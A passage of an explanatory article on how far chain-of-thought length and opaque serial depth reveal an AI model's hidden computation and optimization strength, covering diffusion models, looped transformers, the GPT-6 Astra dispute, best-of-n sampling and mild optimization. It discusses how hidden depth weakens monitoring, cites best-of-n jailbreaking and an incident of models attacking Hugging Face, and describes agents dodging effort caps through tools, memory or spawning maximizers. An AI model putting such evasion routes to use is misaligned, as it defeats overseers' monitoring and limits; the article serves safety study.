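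The second experiment used responses to 800 prompts from real users to examine what the remaining tokens were. A token counted as explained if it matched or resembled the final text at that position or within ten positions of it. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even in the earliest steps. With the top eight, many tokens late in the process were unexplained. By then the model was often nearly certain of one token, so the other seven were probably noise, but Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carried hidden information.

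Someone can read every draft and still not understand how the model got from one to the next. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasons afterwards. It first wrote 9, filled in the reasoning further along in the text over the next three steps, and then changed the answer to 8. Someone reading the finished text from left to right would wrongly think the model reached 8 before it wrote the reasoning.

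In another case, an intermediate result needed for later terms appeared only in the model's drafts. The model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a term ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold".

Engels and colleagues also gave both models a set of *monitorability* tests, which measure how well a second model can infer facts about the first model's behavior from its writing. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same. However, most of the answers ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma works like an ordinary model from one block to the next, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning within a block. Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend on details of this model, especially that the vectors are mixtures of token vectors. They also warn that heavy reinforcement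 learning could make such vectors harder to interpret.

### Deciding what is readable before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user choose which points count as readable and suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or a model standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from the text at a given point. The other is to look at how the model was trained. If it was trained to imitate human writing at that point, its words there should mean roughly what they mean to people. This argument becomes weaker the more that training also rewarded something else, such as getting the right answer.

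Redwood Research published a version with fixed rules in September 2026 and developed it further in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that early training, apart from a few with a set meaning, such as an end-of-text marker.
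- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Training therefore must not pass gradients back through the tokens the way it does between ordinary layers, because that would tune the tokens to be useful for the next step regardless of what they mean to people.

These rules are stricter than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' suggestions about vectors and more lenient about text:

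| What passes between steps | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary chain of thought | Readable | Readable |
| A chain that reinforcement learning has garbled | Less readable the more it has changed | Readable |
| Drafts in a diffusion model that passes only tokens | Readable | Readable |
| Mixtures of token vectors | Readable | Not readable |
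| Vectors trained only to be useful | Probably not readable | Not readable |

DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth under Redwood's rules, regardless of what Engels and colleagues can decode from its vectors. The Redwood researchers value such decoding but doubt that it can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect it to work less well on larger models.

The Redwood researchers count a chain of thought as readable even if it is garbled, which seems odd. They accept this because they want developers to be able to work out the depth from the design and the training plan alone, before they train the model, and nobody can say in advance how legible a chain will be after months of reinforcement learning. A low depth therefore guarantees only that the serial work passes through tokens, and a person may still be unable to follow them.

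The third condition is needed because a developer could train one network to translate a model's top-layer vectors into long passages of English and another to translate the passages back into vectors. The model could then appear to reason in English while the words served as a code for the vectors. Under this condition, the passages wouldn't count as readable because the training would reward them for reproducing the vectors.

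### Depth in open-weight models

The Redwood researchers applied their measure to models whose weights and architecture are public. A standard transformer has a depth of roughly

*L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *d* is the length of the vectors and *S* the number of tokens in the context. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 10,000 tokens, this comes to 32 × 79 = 2,528.

Opaque depth correlated strongly with the number of layers across the open-weight models, and no model that reasons in a written chain had an opaque depth above 17,000. Opaque depth has risen slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If developers increase those parameters in proportion to the square root of training computation, and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, opaque depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four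 years. The serial depth of reasoning has grown much faster because developers have had their models write longer chains.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 stood out. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers has two normalization procedures that repeat many times. Each procedure has a depth of about 100, so together they add about 12,200 to the total. But each works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be carrying out hidden reasoning, and the Redwood researchers call its effect on the total a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is deeper than other models of its size because it replaces some attention with a form of recurrence. The researchers consider this somewhat concerning, but less so than if the same depth came from ordinary layers.

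Opaque serial depth also doesn't measure how much work happens in parallel. Many models that exchange vectors could do far more hidden computation than one model with the same opaque serial depth. The Redwood researchers therefore suggest also tracking the largest amount of computation that happens without passing through readable text.

### Running the same layers again

A *looped transformer*, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers more than once for each token. Suppose a model has six layers and repeats the middle two three times. Each token then goes through the layers in the order

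1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6.

This gives ten layers of processing with the parameters of six. The second run of layer 3 uses the same weights as the first but works on different numbers, because its input is the output of layer 4. After layer 6, the model writes a token as usual, and the next pass begins at layer 1. Looping raises the depth between two tokens from six layers to ten, but the chain of thought remains, and text is still the only route from the top layer to the bottom.

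The model in this example needs less memory than one with ten separate layers, since it stores layers 3 and 4 only once. It does as much arithmetic, because repeating a layer takes as many operations as running a separate one. The estimate of 2*NT* operations for a chain must therefore count each looped parameter once per run.

Sharing stored vectors between loops could increase serial depth much more. In the example, the first run of layer 3 at position 8 normally reads only what the first run of layer 3 received at position 7. To save memory, a designer could let all three runs share one set of stored vectors. The first run at position 8 could then read vectors from the third run at position 7, so a path could drop back to an earlier loop as it moves right. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens, as in a recurrent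 network.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) described the reaction in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, published in Fortune on 3 September, the day OpenAI released the model.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company appeared to have crossed one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that chains of thought had been among the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

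*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* quotes a reply on X from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, "including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about Astra's architecture later. He expected monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

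OpenAI has therefore confirmed a limit on Astra's depth, but it is less clear whether it has confirmed that Astra uses looping. Kahn states the looping as fact and reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique. That would confirm the looping, but none of the remarks he quotes mentions loops. Later in September, the Redwood researchers wrote only that some reporting suggests Astra may be a looped transformer.

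A looped transformer outputs a token at the end of each forward pass, and those tokens can form a chain of thought. Kahn also writes that the final answer is a looped transformer's only natural-language output, but that is instead true of a continuous latent chain that outputs no tokens along the way.

The defense of looping is that it is just another way to add layers. A model that runs 60 layers twice has the same depth between tokens as a model with 120 separate layers. The looped model also can't compute anything in a pass that the 120-layer model couldn't, because a developer could copy the 60 layers' weights into both halves of the 120-layer model. So anyone who accepts the depth of a 120-layer model has no reason to object to the depth of 60 layers run twice.

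If Pachocki's figure is right, this answers the objection to the current Astra, but several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about what would come next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He asked for an industry standard with technical specifications.

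To go from 120 layers to 1,200 by adding layers, a developer would have to store and train ten times as many. Looping a model more times adds no parameters, and some designs allow the number of loops to vary from one token to the next. More loops still require more computation, and they help only if the model has learned to use them, so developers may not find very deep looping worthwhile. But we can't tell from the depth of today's models how far developers will go.

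The factor of two is also hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't calculate Astra's from the ratio. It's also unclear from the statement how Astra's depth compares with that of the models OpenAI released just before it. The Redwood researchers think it plausible that these were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. At the rate they estimate for ordinary scaling, depth would take three to four years to double and more than five to triple. Even a tripling would be a small increase in serial depth compared with that from a latent chain of 1,000 steps.

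OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor, based on evaluations of whether the model could evade oversight, and calls the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The company added that Astra still seems to have trouble concealing the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, for example by examining the model's internal activations or getting it to write more in its chain of thought.

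Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this decline comes from greater depth. The Redwood researchers call the cause unclear, though they write that the public evidence is consistent with architectural changes contributing significantly. Stronger models also tend to write shorter chains, which give a monitor less text to examine even if the depth per token stays the same. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a shallower model of known depth that was otherwise trained the same way.

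## What reasoning length says about optimization strength

Optimization strength describes the result a process reaches, whereas token count, total work and serial depth describe the computation behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring strength in bits. Rank every possible outcome from best to worst, find the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and calculate

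strength = −log₂(share).

Reaching the best of eight possible outcomes counts as 3 bits of optimization. Reaching the second best counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. A one-in-a-million result counts as about 20 bits, and each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

The formula does not account for how the process found the outcome. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained in the comments that the formula leaves out the number of trials and the number of trials in series, which are roughly total work and serial depth. Another reader distinguished power, which is visible in the results, from effort, which depends on the search method. Converting the length of a chain of thought into bits therefore requires knowing or assuming how the model searched.

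### What the bits depend on

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead weights each outcome by its probability under a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing. A strength of 2 bits means a result at least as good as the agent's had a one-in-four chance under the default distribution.

The number of bits of optimization can depend heavily on the choice of default. A commenter on the post points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the default chance is one in two in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, getting a taco counts as 1 bit of optimization in Berkeley and about 20 bits in the desert. The commenter argues that choosing the default is the entire problem, since it requires knowing beforehand which results are hard to get.

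For a language model, the default could be random guessing, the model before some stage of training, or the same model answering without a chain of thought. A correct answer to a four-choice question counts as 2 bits of optimization relative to random guessing, but only 0.15 bits relative to a model that gets it right 90% of the time without a chain of thought.

The result also depends on how outcomes are ranked. Even a random-looking sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits on a ranking that puts it first. Yudkowsky therefore allows an observer to assume a preference only if doing so shortens the total description of events, including the description of the preference. A model that does badly at its assigned task may be doing well on some other ranking, but we can't tell which one from the length of its chain of thought.

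Bits of optimization depend only on how outcomes are ranked, so they don't measure how much better one result is than another. Commenters on *How to measure optimisation power* consider a problem where half of all solutions have 99% of the maximum value. One bit is enough to reach one of those solutions, and another 100 bits can add at most 1% of the maximum.

Another commenter there compares two problems that each have one right answer among 2^1,000 possibilities, so solving either counts as 1,000 bits of optimization. The first is to find the 1,000-bit number that gives a required total when added to a given number. This is subtraction, which needs only constant depth. The second is to find the only way of setting 1,000 true/false variables that satisfies a formula, and nobody knows a fast method that always works for this problem.

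### Three ways to find the best of 1,024 settings

Suppose a machine has 1,024 speed settings. Faster settings are better up to some limit. Above it the machine jams, which is worse than running at any safe speed. A model is told that setting 1 is safe but not where the limit is. It can use ten tokens to work out whether a given setting jams. Finding the fastest safe setting counts as 10 bits of optimization, because only one setting in 1,024 ranks that high.

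The model could write 1,024 separate drafts, each testing one setting, and a program could compare the results at the end. The model could also test all 1,024 in one long chain, or it could use the order of the settings and test number 513 first. If 513 is safe, the best setting is between 513 and 1,024, and otherwise it is between 1 and 512. Each further test halves the range, so ten tests in total leave a single setting.

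| Search | Longest chain | Total work | Serial depth | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate drafts | 10 tokens | 1,024 tests | 1 test | 10 bits |
| Full list in one chain | 10,240 tokens | 1,024 tests | 1 test | 10 bits |
| Halving search | 100 tokens | 10 tests | 10 tests | 10 bits |

The table leaves out the final comparison of results. If this is done in pairs, it adds at most ten rounds to both the separate drafts and the full list. The full list's chain is about 100 times as long as the halving search's, but its tests have a tenth of the serial depth because none depends on another.

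Halving works only because the settings are in order. If the machine jammed at random settings, the model would learn nothing about the others from testing one, and it might have to test nearly all of them to be sure it had found the best.

Chains of the same length can also differ in optimization strength. For example, a lock might have 1,024 switches and click whenever one is in the right position. At ten tokens per switch, a chain of 10,240 tokens finds the one correct combination among 2^1,024, which is 1,024 bits of optimization. Going through the full list of speed settings takes as many tokens and as many independent tests, but gives only 10 bits.

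### Choosing the best of n drafts

Developers often generate the separate drafts at random, in a method called *best-of-n sampling*. A model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, a scoring function rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. Random drafts can repeat, so 1,024 drafts from 1,024 equally likely settings include the best one about 63% of the time.

Researchers usually measure the effect of selection with the *KL divergence*, which compares how likely each answer is with and without selection. It takes the logarithm of that ratio and averages it over the answers that selection produces. A widely used formula gives

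KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 1,024, this is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 in units of the natural logarithm, or 8.56 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model gives two answers equally often. At most, selection makes the model give the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when drafts rarely repeat, which holds if *n*² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1.

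The speed settings have the same problem. With 10,240 random drafts, the formula gives 11.9 bits, but choosing among 1,024 equally likely settings can produce a divergence of at most 10 bits.

KL divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution of answers, while optimization strength measures how high the chosen answer ranks. When the drafts never repeat, the best of 1,024 has an average strength of 10.8 bits. A single random draft averages 1.4 bits by Yudkowsky's formula, because some random answers rank high by luck.

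Each doubling of the number of drafts, *n*, adds roughly one bit, so the returns diminish quickly. Beirami and colleagues prove that the selected answer beats a fresh one from the same model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for four drafts and 99.9% for 1,024.

Selecting from *n* drafts also can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely as before, because an answer can win only if at least one draft contains it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) includes this limit as an extreme case of its bounds on other divergences. But a reader can't tell the number of drafts from the winning answer, which may be as short as any other.

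A model can also choose between drafts several times within one answer. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing block by block generally gives a similar tradeoff between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many drafts as choosing between whole answers. Suppose an answer has ten blocks and the scoring function can recognize the better of two drafts for each block. The model can then pick one of 1,024 combinations after writing 20 blocks, whereas writing every combination in full would take 10,240 blocks. Working serially saves this writing because each new block continues the text chosen so far.

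### What a token limit does limit

Inferring optimization strength from reasoning length is most convincing when a model has fixed weights, uses no tools and produces a single chain. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, a cap of 1,000 tokens allows about 16 trillion operations with its parameters and a serial path of at most 32,032 layers. Anything the model works out about the question has to fit within those limits. They matter most for problems with no known parallel shortcut, such as iterated squaring.

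To turn a limit on computation into a limit on bits, we also need to know how much the model learns from each test. At ten tokens per test, 1,000 tokens allow 100 written tests. If each test reveals nothing about other options and the model starts with no information about which are good, its chance of finding an option in the top share *p* is at most about 100*p*. The chance of a 20-bit result would be about 1 in 10,000, so the model will usually get around 7 or 8 bits.

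Now suppose the options have a useful structure and each test gives a yes-or-no answer. The 100 tests have 2^100 possible sequences of answers, so they can lead to at most 2^100 different choices. The chance of hitting a particular target among *N* equally likely ones is then at most 2^100/*N*, which allows a strength of 100 bits, as in a lock with 100 switches. A length of 1,000 tokens therefore puts a useful limit on optimization strength in the first case but almost no limit in this one.

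A forward pass can compare many options in parallel, but even the first limit depends on the model testing one option at a time and writing each test down. The number of written tests is therefore usable as a limit only if we know how many unwritten tests fit into each pass.

### Optimization that a token count misses

A model may already have done the search during training. If it has learned that 700 is the fastest safe setting, it can answer in a single forward pass. The answer then represents 10 bits of optimization relative to a random setting, but 0 bits relative to the model's answer without a chain. Yudkowsky describes a similar ambiguity in Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, when they built it, but the program still had to search for moves in every game.

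Using the model's immediate answers as the default isolates what reasoning adds. This default is a poor choice for judging what a model can achieve overall, because the score excludes anything training has stored in the weights. A very capable model could score close to zero because it rarely needs to reason. This also affects comparisons between models, since stronger ones sometimes solve the same problems with far fewer tokens.

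Parallel sampling is a second way to apply more optimization than a token count shows. A developer who runs 1,024 short chains and returns one has used 1,024 times the computation of the returned chain. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used this method, called best-of-*n*, to get models to break their safety rules, and that it is effective. The attack can be strong even when no single attempt involves much reasoning.

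A model with tools can start a long search with a short command. It could write a 20-token instruction to run a program that tests all 1,024 speed settings, or a billion settings, and then copy the result into its answer. The model's token count doesn't measure the program's work or its serial depth.

Memory lets a model spread one search over many short runs. In the halving search, a model could do one test, save the remaining range to a file and stop. A later run could read the file and do the next test. After ten runs, the system would have done ten dependent tests, though each chain would contain only one test and a short note.

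A model with a latent chain could do the ten tests without writing any of them down and reach the same 10 bits. Limits based on tokens therefore also need a limit on opaque serial depth.

Reasoning length can also overstate optimization strength, since dots or repeated checks add tokens without improving the result once a model has settled on an answer. A long attempt can even lead the model to abandon a correct answer, so the final result may be worse than an immediate answer would have been.

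### Limiting how hard an agent tries

Some AI safety researchers want to build agents that optimize only mildly. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. The AI should paint the car and stop, but a maximizer would keep using resources to raise the chance that at least one car is pink from 99.9% to 99.99% and beyond.

Limiting how much an agent thinks looks like a natural way to achieve this. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* illustrates the idea with a machine that sells tickets for a fixed price *c*. Each ticket shows a random number between 0 and 1, and the player can cash in only the highest one, for that amount. Another ticket raises a current best of *b* by (1 − *b*)²/2 on average. A player who wants the most money should therefore stop once

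*b* ≥ 1 − √(2*c*).

At a price of 0.02, the player stops at the first ticket above 0.8, after five tickets on average. At 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the average to 50 tickets. The lower price raises the player's minimum strength from 2.3 bits to 5.6.

So an agent that maximizes its total reward, minus a penalty for thinking, will settle for a good enough plan. Developers can already build such penalties into neural networks. The post cites Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, a design in which a network learns how long to process each input and training penalizes longer processing.

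Arbital's main objection to relying on low effort is that the agent can get someone else to do the work. A sufficiently capable AI might need little effort to build a second AI that optimizes as hard as it can, and the result would then not be mild at all.

The speed settings show what different limits on effort would block:

| Limit | Separate drafts | Full list | Halving search |
|---|---|---|---|
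| 1,000 tokens per chain | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| 100 tests in total | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| 5 tests in sequence | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

A token cap limits the length of each chain. A compute cap limits total work, provided it covers every sample, helper model and tool. A depth cap limits how many steps can build on one another. All three searches reach 10 bits, and each gets past at least one of the caps.

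Applying all three caps together would block all three searches, but a different search could still find the best setting. The model could test three settings at a time, which splits the range into four parts each round. Five rounds are enough, because 4⁵ = 1,024. This takes 15 tests and 150 tokens, with a serial depth of 5 tests. A model that has learned the answer in training also stays well within every limit.

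The depth cap in the table is idealized, because nobody can easily determine which tokens depend on which. In practice, a developer would have to limit the longest possible path through all the passes. That cap would also block the full list, even though its tests could have run in parallel. Unlike a plain token cap, it would also restrict hidden depth.

The effort settings in commercial products are looser than any of these caps. Anthropic describes the setting for its Claude models as a "behavioral signal". At higher effort, Claude's reasoning is longer, and it makes more tool calls and checks more of its work, so a comparison between settings doesn't vary reasoning length alone. The amount of work still depends on the problem, so a low setting doesn't set a fixed limit on computation.

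### Training an agent to use fewer tokens

A per-token penalty during training gives an agent an incentive to move work to wherever it uses the fewest tokens. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for finding the fastest safe setting and loses 0.0001 points per token. The penalty is 1.024 points for the full list, more than the answer earns, and 0.01 for the halving search. It is 0.002 for a 20-token command that starts an outside program, even if the program then tests all 1,024 settings. If the agent can use such a program, training favors the command.

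Without tools, repeated training on the same machine could teach the agent to remember the limit and answer immediately. If the penalty covers only the chain of thought, the agent could also write its intermediate results in the answer or in a file. In each case the token count falls, but the result is still worth 10 bits compared with a random choice.

Penalizing all computation closes some of these routes, but it is hard to define what should count. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* says that the agent should be responsible for thinking done by the programs and successors it creates, but not for all future human thinking. The penalty would also apply to the computation used to carry out a plan, so it would favor plans that take little computation to carry out, which is not the same as searching less hard for a plan.

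The post suggests that even a flawed penalty might make an agent less likely to find a way around it, because an agent that accepts the first good enough plan is less likely to keep searching. But once the agent escapes the penalty, it no longer has a reason to think less, so it goes back to maximizing. With a constant 0.1% chance of escape per step, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 steps. A partial escape can make further escapes more likely, so behavior could change abruptly.

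These arguments come from a toy model, not from experiments on language models. The post calls its argument rough and exploratory, and its author doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mild optimization.

### Limiting outcomes instead

*Quantilization* limits how an agent chooses among actions without restricting its computation. Jessica Taylor developed it in a 2016 workshop paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarized her results in *New paper* (2015). The agent starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, and ranks the actions by expected utility. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks at random from the top 10%, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

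A 0.1-quantilizer discards 90% of the baseline's probability and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. The expected harm from its choice is therefore at most ten times the baseline's, even if the utility function ignores that harm. For example, if the baseline takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000, whereas a maximizer could take it every time.

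Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, since drawing *n* drafts makes any answer at most *n* times as likely. Arbital gives another reason to prefer quantilization to *satisficing*, which accepts any plan above some threshold. A satisficer may build a maximizer as readily as it does anything else that meets the threshold. According to MIRI, a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if that would be a bizarre action in the baseline.

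A model that quantilizes can think for a long time without optimizing strongly. It could test all 1,024 speed settings in a chain of 10,240 tokens, rank them, and choose one at random from the top quarter. That choice provides at least 2 bits of optimization and 3.4 on average, although the chain contains enough information to pick the best setting, which would provide 10. Limiting the chain to 100 tokens wouldn't weaken the optimization if the model used the halving search to pick the best setting.

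The guarantee depends on the baseline. If ordinary actions in it are often very harmful, ten times that harm may be unacceptable. MIRI says Taylor also found that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately, the factors of ten multiply, so a sequence of actions can be up to 10 billion times as likely as in the baseline. Arbital raises the opposite worry, that a quantilizer may do too little when good long-term outcomes are very unlikely under the status quo.

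### When length supports a bound

What someone can conclude from length depends on what else they know:

| What is known | What length supports |
|---|---|
| Only the length of one chain | No bound on strength in either direction |
| All tokens in all samples, the model's size and its depth per token, with no tools or outside memory | Upper bounds on total work and serial depth at answer time |
| The same, plus how many options each token can test and how much a test reveals | An upper bound on the strength that reasoning adds |
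| A procedure that draws answers from the baseline, scores them correctly and keeps the best, with a known length per draft | A lower bound on average strength |

Reasoning length gives an upper bound on optimization strength only if the default for comparison is the same model's answer without reasoning. With any other default, the measured strength includes whatever training stored in the weights, which no cap on reasoning at answer time can limit. The bound is useful mainly when testing one option reveals little about the others. If the options are ordered settings or separate switches, a few hundred tokens can already allow more bits than the problem contains.

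The search procedure gives a lower bound on optimization strength, and the token count only shows how many times the procedure ran. If a program uses 10,240 tokens to write ten-token drafts that rarely repeat, it compares 1,024 drafts, so the highest-scoring draft has an average strength of about 10.8 bits. The bits measure how high that draft ranks under the scoring function, and it may rank low by the user's standards if the function gives high scores to bad answers.

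A problem's minimum chain length doesn't by itself give a lower bound on optimization strength. If every correct method needs at least 1,000 tokens, a shorter chain can't have solved the problem reliably, but a chain of 1,000 tokens may still have failed. Someone has to check the answer to find out. Once they have the answer, a ranking and a default distribution, they can calculate the optimization strength without counting tokens.
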